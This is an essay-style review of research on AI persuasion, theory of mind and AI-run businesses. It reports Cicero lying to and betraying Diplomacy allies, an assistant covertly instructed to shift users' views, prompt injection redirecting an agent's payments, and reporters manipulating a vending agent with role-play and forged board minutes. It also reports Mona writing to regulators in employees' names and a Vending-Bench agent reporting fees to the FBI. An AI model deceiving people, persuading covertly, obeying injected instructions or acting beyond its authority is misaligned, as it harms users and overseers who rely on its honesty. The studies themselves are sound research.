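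However, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6, or 54 percent, which implies about three claims before and between four and five after. The unrestricted AI made about 12 times as many claims as the uncoached debaters and led them by 6.0 points. If each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount, that amount is about 1.7 points. Coaching should then have gained the debaters about one point, and it did. But the slowed-down AI tied with the coached debaters, even though it made more than twice as many claims and should have beaten them by about two points.

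So each of the debaters' claims may have been more persuasive than each of the AI's. The researchers themselves estimated that people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI when both made the same number of claims, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader, but the humans were better at asking questions to learn about the other person. Simon reports that in a large British study of 19 models, tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and backgrounds did not make them much more persuasive, but adding facts did.

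Some of the AI's advantage in volume also came from the rules of the experiment. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human messages, and people could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker who texts voters can paste in an answer prepared the day before. Debaters with eight hours of research could presumably have prepared some long, detailed answers.

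Some models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Smithsonian magazine reports that in the study of 19 models, the chatbots that gave the most information also made the most inaccurate claims. A participant who hears 37 claims in 14 minutes can't check many of them, so giving people many claims, the method that makes AI persuasive, can deceive them without anyone intending it.

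The study of 19 models also found that extra training for persuasion helped more than using a larger model. This supports the idea that a short persuasive conversation is close to a task whose results can be checked. The AI Security Institute does not release most of the transcripts from Hackenburg and colleagues' study, partly because the transcripts and ratings together could be used to train persuasive models.

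### People argue back less

People may also resist an AI less than they resist a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever the participant believed. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI, and others to a person. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less, and it persuaded them more.

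Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with an AI whose position they think is fixed. Arguing makes people think of more reasons for what they already believe, so those who don't argue are easier to persuade. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that it could change its mind, asked them to try to persuade their partner, or gave them a message they couldn't answer.

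This complicates the tie between the debaters and the slowed-down AI. Shorter, slower messages raised the rating of how human the AI seemed by 7.5 points. If participants took it for a person, they may have argued back more, which would have made it less persuasive regardless of how many facts it supplied. Hackenburg and colleagues never asked participants what they thought they were talking to, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

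### Pennies for charity

The fourth experiment measured donations because people give up nothing when they state an opinion on a survey. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. The researchers told the AI to explain what donations achieve in practice.

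In the current version of the paper, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, a little over three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. An earlier version reported increases of 17.2 and 6.4 pence. Participants rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. The researchers did not test a slowed-down AI here, so it's unclear whether volume explains this result too.

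The sums are tiny, and Linch objects that the result may not carry over to ordinary donations. The firm's 22,583 donors had given £824,297, or about £36.50 each, while participants in the experiment could give at most the £1 they had just received. The researchers could no longer detect any effect when they gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later.

### Elections and earlier comparisons

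Opinions about candidates are harder to move than opinions about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a model argued for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans took part in conversations of about six minutes, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In the United States, opposing voters moved almost four points toward one candidate and a little over two toward the other. In Canada and Poland, the shift was about ten points.

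A conversation with an AI moved people by 10 to 14 points on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs. Similar conversations about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris in the late summer of 2024 moved Americans less, perhaps because they had already heard a great deal about both candidates. Even these smaller effects exceeded those usually found for video advertisements. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effects did not depend on hiding its purpose.

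These election experiments had no human persuaders for comparison. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with people, with 17,422 participants in total, and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness. Differences in the model, the subject and the design of the conversation together accounted for about 82 percent of the variation between studies, but that figure is very uncertain because the analysis had only 12 effect sizes.

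The meta-analysis covers an earlier generation of models. Its finding of rough parity is compatible with the results of Hackenburg and colleagues, who used newer models, told them to supply information and let them write at length. But the finding is a reason not to treat AI's lead as fixed, since a different setup can remove it.

### How long the effects last

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) gave early evidence that the effects could last. GPT-4 Turbo discussed the evidence with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by about 20 percent, and Linch notes that the reduction lasted at least two months. This was surprising because many psychologists had thought that such beliefs meet psychological needs and therefore resist evidence.

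Later experiments have found less durable effects. About a third of the effect in the election experiments remained after more than a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically five to ten months after the conversations, and AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially.

A conspiracy theory is a claim about facts, so good evidence may settle the matter for some people, whereas an opinion about the pension age depends more on what someone has read or heard recently. But the follow-ups also took place at different times, and nobody knows what Costello and colleagues would have found after ten months.

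### Eight weeks of quiet argument

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure the persuasive conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade users. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other common features, and 3,160 registered American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

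For the next eight weeks, one group used an assistant secretly instructed to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The assistant could raise the subject at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally. The other participants used the ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. The researchers chose this subject because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to everyday questions about work and money.

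Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, while a single open conversation shifted it by 21. These figures measure changes in the share of people who support the proposal, so they can't be compared with the points in the other experiments. On a five-point scale of agreement, the open conversation moved people by 0.49, which is equivalent to about 12 points on a 100-point scale and close to the 12.9 that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

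On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect 0.36, about ten times as large. Part of the difference is that many people never encountered the argument. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant, 40 percent of the covert group never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. The instructions raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was about

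0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

Lack of exposure therefore explains a factor of about two, which leaves a factor of about five unexplained. The assistant wrote about 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert remark might have been weeks old by the final survey. Repetition did not make up for the brevity and delay. Users whose habits gave the assistant the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were persuaded no more.

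The same two models could persuade people. In a separate test, they moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in open conversations. Velez and colleagues did not train a model specifically for covert persuasion or have it argue more forcefully, though a company could do either. They expect a more forceful approach would be easier to detect.

This was partly manipulation by Simon's definition because the assistant hid its purpose, although users could read and reject every argument it made. Some users noticed, and the covert group was slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

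### What a paid conversation leaves out

Getting someone's attention is a large part of persuasion, and most experiments pay participants for it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, observe that most research on AI persuasion relies on this enforced exposure. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, therefore separate receiving a message from accepting it. Simon reports their estimate that, once the cost of reaching people is included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is useful but much smaller than the low cost of running a chatbot would suggest.

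The experiments also include no opposing speaker. In an election, a trial or a staff meeting, someone usually argues the other side and may point out that a statistic is false or misleading. Competitive debaters train to rebut opponents, but Hackenburg and colleagues' test gave them none. If AI is more persuasive mainly because it supplies more facts, an opponent using a similar model could supply as many for the other side.

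The experiments also don't show how well AI persuades in speech or in person. Reading 294 words is quick, but saying them takes about two minutes, and few people would listen to a stranger that long without interrupting. Canvassers normally rely on their voice and manner, which they couldn't use in a text chat. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, so the canvassers might not have gained much from being seen and heard.

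Finally, the persuaders were strangers to their audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI may not have the same advantage over someone the audience already knows and trusts, such as a doctor writing to a patient. Velez and colleagues came closest to testing a lasting relationship with an AI. Users' trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks. The covert arguments seemed to work somewhat better on users who trusted it, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

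## Negotiation, deception and group games

In most persuasion experiments, the other person had agreed to listen and had no reason to mislead the AI. Negotiators, poker players and politicians deal with people who have their own aims and may hide them. Dealing with such people takes what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to understand what people do in terms of what they believe and want.

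In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket can distinguish Sally's belief from the facts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the debate about language models to Michal Kosinski, who reported that models such as GPT-3.5 passed tests like this without being trained for them. Other researchers then found that small changes to the stories made models fail.

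Even reliably passing a false-belief test would be weak evidence that a model reasons about beliefs, because the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" also gives the right answer. The test also requires only a prediction, whereas a negotiator has to find out what the other side believes and then change it.

### Asking before telling

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game called MindGames. The player has to get a target to choose one of three proposals, each of which affects three things. In a game about AI policy, these are the safety of language models, the speed of development and public trust. The player knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them.

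Suppose the target values development speed, safety and trust, and initially prefers proposal C, while the player wants A. If the player reveals that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, the target switches to A. But if the target also learns that B improves both speed and trust, it chooses B. The player therefore has to reveal the right facts and withhold the rest.

The target is a program that always chooses the option that best fits its preferences, given what it knows. It answers questions about both but never offers information unprompted. Players can't lie to it. In one version of the game they can see its knowledge and preferences, and in the other they have to ask.

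When they had to ask for information, 124 people persuaded the target 29 percent of the time, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, did no better than chance. When they could see everything, o1-preview succeeded 78 percent of the time and people 22 percent. People's results varied widely, with some never persuading the target and others always doing so.

The model's main problem was that it seldom asked about the hidden preferences. A hint that questions might help made little difference. But when the researchers made it choose on every turn between asking and telling, it won 80 percent of a small set of 20 games with the preferences hidden, so it could plan well once it had the answers. GPT-5.5 had a similar weakness on the altered computer tasks, where it could work around almost any change it noticed but failed to notice some.

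A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested a newer model, o3, and added human targets. Some of these people role-played preferences that the researchers assigned, and others followed their own. The table gives the percentage of games in which the target chose the player's proposal.

| Target | People, must ask | o3, must ask | People, shown | o3, shown |
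| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program | 29 | 6 | 22 | 65 |
| Person with assigned preferences | 34 | 51 | 35 | 66 |
| Person with own preferences | 37 | 43 | 54 | 94 |

The last row is uncertain because o3 played only 23 and 18 games there. Its leads over people in the "must ask" columns could be due to chance. But o3 clearly did far better against people than against the program. It asked the role-players only 0.4 questions per game when their preferences were hidden, and it stated more than twice as many facts as the human players did.

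People are easier targets partly because they cooperate. They say what they want without being asked, and they accept proposals that suit both sides. The role-players almost never chose worse than the program would have on the same information, and in 19 percent of games they chose better, so they were not simply gullible.

This helps explain how AI could beat champion debaters in short conversations by supplying more facts. Listeners who say what they think and weigh whatever they hear are easier to persuade that way. An experienced negotiator reveals less, and o3's habit of telling everything would be a handicap against one.

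### Newer models, silent opponents

Both o1-preview and o3 are old by the standards of late 2026, and GPT-5 already did better in related tests. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could change characters' beliefs without talking, by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For example, a model can make Liam wrongly believe that a clock is in the lobby by letting him see it there, sending him away and then moving it. Harder goals involve what Liam thinks Ava believes.

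GPT-5 solved about 80 percent of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, although its results varied more across settings. The researchers also turned each task into a set of questions. On tasks that involved a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all the questions correctly 81 percent of the time but achieved the goal only 48 percent of the time. GPT-5 scored 77 percent on the questions and 80 percent on the goals, so the gap between answering and acting is not a permanent feature of language models. However, the characters in these tasks go wherever the player sends them and have no goals of their own.

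*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) had people and language models play rock-paper-scissors against three programs that tried to win. The simplest did not model the player, the second predicted the player's choice, and the third allowed for the player predicting its choice in return. GPT-5 scored above the human average against all three. Its scores rose as the programs became more sophisticated, while people's scores fell.

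In a second game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk and the employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 and people did about equally well. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.37 points a round, compared with 0.55 for people. When the researchers told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own, it averaged 0.56. Like o1-preview, it had an ability that it used only when the task was set up to require it.

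### What a bluff depends on

Rock-paper-scissors has two players and no secrets. A bluff is harder, and each additional player makes it harder still. Suppose Ann and Ben are playing for a pot of £10, and Ann holds a card that is sure to lose. She bets £10 anyway. If Ben folds, she wins the pot, and if he calls, she loses her bet. If he folds with probability *p*, her average gain in pounds is

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

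So the bluff pays if Ben folds more than half the time. Ben would be risking £10 to win £20, so he should call if he thinks there is more than a one in three chance that Ann is bluffing. Ann knows her card, but she has to estimate what Ben thinks it is.

Now Cara joins the game, glimpses Ann's card and acts before Ben. If Cara calls, Ben may conclude that the card is weak, but only if he knows that she saw it. Ann therefore has to keep track of what Ben thinks Cara knows, or she may bluff when Ben already has good reason to call.

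Specialized programs mastered this kind of reasoning years ago. In 2019, Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, bluffed human players into folding. It learned mostly by playing against itself, a method that works less well when players also need to cooperate, as in the board game Diplomacy.

### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for territory. On each turn they talk privately in pairs and then submit their moves simultaneously. One player's army can support another's, so allies do much better than players who act alone, but no promise is binding.

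In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a program that played Diplomacy in ordinary English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that an earlier program trained by self-play was superhuman in two-player versions but did poorly in games with several people, because it did not behave as human allies expected. They therefore trained Cicero's language model on 12.9 million messages from games between people.

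Cicero combined this language model with a planning engine, which predicted what every player would do and chose Cicero's own moves. The engine then gave the language model planned moves for Cicero and the message's recipient, and the model wrote a message to match. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much to an enemy.

To predict a player's move, the engine started from what people usually do after such a conversation, then shifted toward whatever would benefit that player:

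probability of a move ∝ (probability in human play) × e^(value of the move ÷ λ)

A higher λ (lambda) keeps the prediction closer to human habits. Suppose an ally has promised support, people keep such promises 90 percent of the time, and betrayal would raise the ally's expected score by 0.05. The predicted chance of betrayal rises from 10 percent to about 15 percent if λ is 0.1, and to 57 percent if λ is 0.02. Cicero could therefore allow for a broken promise without judging whether a message was a lie.

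The engine also dealt with Ann's problem. When it predicted a player's moves, it used only the conversation between that player and Cicero, so it did not assume that a victim knew of a secret plan.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know that one of their opponents was a program. It averaged 25.8 percent of the available score, compared with 12.4 percent for the people, and ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game.

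### Winning without persuading

A high score does not show that Cicero was good at diplomacy in the ordinary sense. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 more games, this time telling the players that some opponents were programs. Cicero won 20 of them, but it filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if everyone had been equally good. On average it also held more territory than people did with each of the seven countries, which is better evidence of its skill.

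To see who changed whose mind, the researchers asked people for their planned moves before each round of talks. People adopted 21.1 percent of the new moves that other people suggested but only 10.9 percent of those Cicero suggested. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added 0.2 supply centers (the territories that count toward winning), while playing France rather than Russia added 2.8. Copies of one program may have little information to exchange, so this is weaker evidence about talks with people. Still, Cicero seems to have won mainly through planning, as one would expect from the old claim.

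Players also treated Cicero differently once they suspected it was an AI. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that people marked about 5 percent of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 2 percent of their messages to one another. The researchers think players expected Cicero not to hold a grudge.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful", but Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, went through its transcripts and called it an expert liar. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to help England defend the North Sea and, once England believed this, told Germany that they could attack. On another occasion, Cicero went down for ten minutes and explained its absence by claiming to have been on the phone with its girlfriend.

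Much of this follows from Cicero's design. Cicero matched each message to the moves it planned for the current turn, but it made a new plan after every message, and its design didn't require it to keep earlier promises. Its plans for later turns came from a model that imitated people, so a promise about next year was closer to a guess at what a human player might do. The story about the girlfriend is also to be expected from a model trained on human chat. The design explains the broken promises more easily than the North Sea attack, which Cicero had arranged before it offered England protection.

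Wongkamjan and colleagues used software to look for broken commitments. It flagged 0.76 percent of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5 percent of people's messages to one another. Only about half of the flagged cases were real, and the software could not recognize the betrayal of a general alliance. Cicero may well have been more honest than the average Diplomacy player, but the transcripts contradict one developer's stronger claim, quoted by Park and colleagues, that it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally.

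People suspected 14.4 percent of the AI's messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from other people.

### Werewolf and poker among models

Cicero could play only Diplomacy. In February 2026, Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle added two social games for general models, two-player poker and Werewolf, to their Game Arena (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves. The wolves eliminate villagers at night, and by day everyone argues about who the wolves are and votes someone out.

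Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led every ranking at that time, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. Their opponents were other models. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* also ranks models against each other, using ten games of Werewolf between each pair of seven models, with separate ratings for playing a wolf and a villager. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 frontier models played each other over 20,000 hands at a ten-seat table.

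Rankings of this kind only compare how well models deceive or resist other models. The winner might not be able to deceive a person, because every model in the group may share a weakness that people don't have, just as KataGo's games against itself never exposed its blind spot.

### Agents that buy and sell

Bargaining is closer to everyday work than Werewolf is. Suppose a seller would accept £60 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to £100. Any price in between benefits both, and the price determines how they divide the £40 difference. At £70, the buyer gains £30 and the seller £10. But if the buyer's agent reveals the £100 limit, the seller can ask for £99. A good agent therefore has to withhold information, though it doesn't have to lie.

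Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which some agents order food for customers and others represent restaurants. The experiments tested how well the market served its users, whether the order of the offers mattered, and how agents coped with cheating, such as psychological pressure, fake credentials and prompt injection (hiding instructions to the buyer's model in a message).

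Microsoft's researchers found that every model strongly favored the first offer it received. Answering quickly gave a restaurant an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. The models differed much more in how vulnerable they were to cheating. Prompt injection diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest seller, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every tactic.

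This suggests that stronger models are harder to rob, but it is weak evidence that they get better prices. An agent that takes the first offer does not test whether the seller would accept less, and the stronger models also did this. A single purchase also leaves out reputation. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) runs its market for many rounds. Sellers get feedback on earlier purchases before they list their goods again, so they can adjust to what buyers tolerate.

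### What the rules of a game provide

Real groups lack several things that made Cicero possible. Diplomacy has a fixed list of legal moves, so a program can check a promise against what the player then did. It also has a score, so the planning engine could learn which positions were good. And people had left records of more than 40,000 games, including the players' conversations, while similar records hardly exist for office life.

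Games also end, and the league hid usernames during play, so a player whom Cicero had betrayed could not easily take revenge in the next game. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considered its messages only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model their effect on its relationships with other players. Cicero could still win at Diplomacy, but a manager who ignored how messages affect relationships would soon have trouble with staff.

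The rules also make deception easier, because Diplomacy players expect betrayal and forgive it afterward, while colleagues may not. But games remove some of the help that people normally give each other. Colleagues usually explain what they want and correct misunderstandings, as the human targets in MindGames did, so an ordinary meeting may be easier for a model than a negotiation with a silent program.

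### Too honest or too agreeable

Developers train general models to be honest, helpful and pleasant, which could put them at a disadvantage against opponents who are none of these, but honesty explains less of their difficulty than one might expect. MindGames did not allow lying, so honesty was no disadvantage there, and a model can ask questions without being dishonest. In tests by Slater and colleagues, models were worse at creating false beliefs than true ones. The researchers welcomed this as a good sign for safety, but people showed the same gap, and a simpler explanation is that creating a false belief also requires controlling what a character doesn't see.

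The training also does not prevent models from deceiving when a game calls for it. Park and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 killed other players in a game like Werewolf and convinced the survivors it was innocent.

A tendency to please is a more likely cause of trouble. Park and colleagues also cite evidence that chatbots tend to agree with whomever they are talking to, whether or not that person is right. A buyer's agent with this tendency would accept offers too quickly, and an agent trained to give full answers would disclose too much. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may have learned to associate long, informative replies with reward. This would explain why it gave so many facts, but it would not be a full explanation, because o1-preview withheld information well enough once it could see what the target wanted.

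None of these experiments included a direct test, in which the same model would play the same games before and after this training. Part of the problem seems easier to fix, since GPT-4.1 and o1-preview both improved greatly when the task required them to consider the other side before acting.

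## Shops run by AI agents

Running a shop combines much of what the earlier tests examined separately. An agent has to find out what customers want, bargain with suppliers, direct staff and notice when someone is trying to cheat it. The longest-running public cases all involve Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that gives AI agents real businesses to run and reports on how they do.

### Vending machines in two offices

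In spring 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, which they called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

Anthropic's report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes an agent named Claudius that quickly found suppliers of unusual products but lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It gave Anthropic employees 25 percent off, although they made up nearly all of its customers. After someone pointed this out, it announced that it would end the discounts, but it offered them again within days. It also invented people and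 meetings. Then, in what PC Gamer's *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop* calls a "bizarre identity crisis", it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

Later that year Anthropic moved the shop to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and gave it better software for tracking stock and customers. After that, the shop rarely lost money in a week. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures that made Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, which acted as chief executive, helped less. It approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

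The Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its newsroom in late 2025, and its reporters set out to break it. One reporter took more than 140 messages to persuade the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it eventually gave its stock away. Others got it to buy a live fish and, for "marketing", a PlayStation 5. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the machine went bankrupt.

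A second version, with a newer model and a chief executive agent, resisted at first. Then a reporter produced a forged company document and forged board minutes suspending the chief executive's authority, and the shop gave its snacks away again. The upgrade had stopped the cruder tricks, but the agent still had no good way to check whether a document was genuine. A human shopkeeper would probably have phoned a board member. The newsroom was also a much harsher test than most shops face, because dozens of people were competing to fool one agent and could see which tricks worked.

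### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in the Vasastan district of Stockholm on April 18, 2026, according to Business Today (2026). An agent called Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini, managed it by giving human baristas instructions over Slack. Mona's own short instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details by itself, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026).

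Mona handled the preparations well. It arranged electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating, opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers, and advertised for staff on LinkedIn. About 30 people applied to be a barista. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that Mona passed over those with doctorates and, after a voice interview, hired Kajetan Grzelczak, who had made coffee for four years. The café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,659, in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

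Mona made mistakes when ordering supplies. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of employees. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. Grzelczak displayed the strangest purchases and told the news agency AFP, "Ordering isn't really her best suit" (The Express Tribune, 2026).

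Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Once an old order dropped out of the window, Mona could no longer take it into account. This would explain why Mona bought the same thing twice, but not why it bought eggs for a kitchen that can't cook them.

Mona's mistakes also affected people outside the café. It wrote to city regulators in the names of two employees, sent the police a sketch with a permit application, and sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY". Willison objects that the experiment took up the time of people who had not agreed to take part. Mona also acted on unsolicited emails as if they were genuine.

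While running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mona paid suppliers about $15,000 and took about $9,000 in sales. Cafés usually aim to keep ingredient costs to around a third of sales, though a new café has to buy its first stock before it sells anything.

### A stricter manager

By early June, Andon Labs had moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to see how differently it would run the business. Grzelczak, who had worked under both models, told Nextgov/FCW that the first was relaxed and open to ideas. GPT-5.5 checked the stock down to individual boxes, and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some.

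On the day of the visit there were no cinnamon buns, because Mona had not ordered any, and most of the other items on the menu were unavailable too. Mona had also arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key or door code and nowhere to leave the boxes, and had booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff. Some of this may date from Gemini's time. Mona did take advice on small things. It agreed to stop having sandwiches made in advance after Grzelczak pointed out that they spoiled before anyone bought them, though it turned down his request for a sandwich fridge and bought a cheaper cold plate.

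The switch wasn't a clean comparison of two models because GPT-5.5 inherited a café that was nearly out of money, which is a good reason to order less. A screen on the wall showed that 300,000 kronor had fallen to 18,486 since March 15, a loss of 93.8 percent. The Associated Press had reported in May that the original budget was a little over $21,000 and that less than $5,000 was left. Much of the rest had gone on one-time setup costs, according to PBS. At the exchange rate PYMNTS used, $21,000 is about 200,000 kronor, not 300,000, so Andon Labs may have put in more money between the two reports.

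The café still had not made a profit by November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. In the first two weeks, sales averaged about 3,100 kronor a day. Ten customers would each have to spend about 310 kronor ($33) to match that, which is a lot for coffee and a bun. On many days, the fees for running the model equaled or exceeded the café's revenue. With so few customers, better ordering alone would not be enough to keep the café in business.

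### The shop in San Francisco

Andon Market opened in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district on April 1, 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, $100,000, a corporate credit card and internet access. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Luna had authority over stock, prices, opening hours, supplier contracts and hiring.

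In Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna wrote that it makes dozens of decisions a day, such as ordering tinned seafood or changing the work schedule, and asks a human "Board" for help when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. Felix Carson, a clerk, described a smaller role for Luna, telling IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI kept a checklist. When Luna asks him to look for something in the back, he sometimes ignores the request to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover for a loose coaster in photographs of the floor and asked him to pick it up. Carson still called it a "decent manager" because it is flexible when employees need time off.

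An early pay decision by Luna could have caused legal trouble in an ordinary business. Luna paid its two female employees two dollars an hour less than the one man and explained that he had more retail experience, according to SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026). That may be true, and three employees are too few to distinguish a pattern from a coincidence.

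An SFGate reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon in September found no other customers, although the shop was in a good location for passing trade. It stocked board games, paperbacks, soap dispensers and a few snacks. The reporter had to phone Luna to order a soda called Olipop, even though Carson was standing at the counter, and Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

By then the balance had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the model. The real loss is probably larger, because five months' rent comes to $37,500. That is nearly all of the $40,000 drop, so the displayed balance must leave out either the rent or most of the wages.

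### Dismissing an employee

In August, Andon Labs announced that, for the first time as far as it knew, an AI boss had fired a human employee. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts despite warnings and extra training, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. SFGate adds that the employee had left the shop unattended and charged snacks to the shop's credit card.

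Luna had written an employee handbook with a lateness policy but then forgot about it. It took no action until Andon Labs asked it to compare the attendance records with the shop's rules. It first proposed a formal warning, recommended dismissal only after further guidance, and left the conversation with the employee to a human. According to Pirate Wires (2026), Andon Labs wrote that Luna "needed a nudge from us".

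Calling this an AI's decision therefore overstates the agent's role. People chose the moment, pointed to the rule, pushed for a stronger response than the agent first gave, and delivered the news. A human manager might also have hesitated to dismiss someone, but a manager who had to cover the missed hours would be unlikely to overlook 17 late arrivals.

A colleague of the dismissed employee told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had, partly because his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity." He was more worried that Luna did not run the shop profitably.

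The staff also know that Luna's power over them is limited. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, and Fortune (2026) quotes the company's promise that nobody's livelihood depends "on an AI's judgment alone." The café's arrangements passed an inspection by Sweden's labor authorities. These protections are sensible, but with them in place neither business can show whether an agent could manage people whose jobs really depended on it.

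### A simulated year of sales

Andon Labs also tests models on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business. In the first version, from February 2025, an agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, ordered goods by email and set prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But its results varied widely between runs. In one run the model wrongly decided that its business had failed, tried to close it, and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

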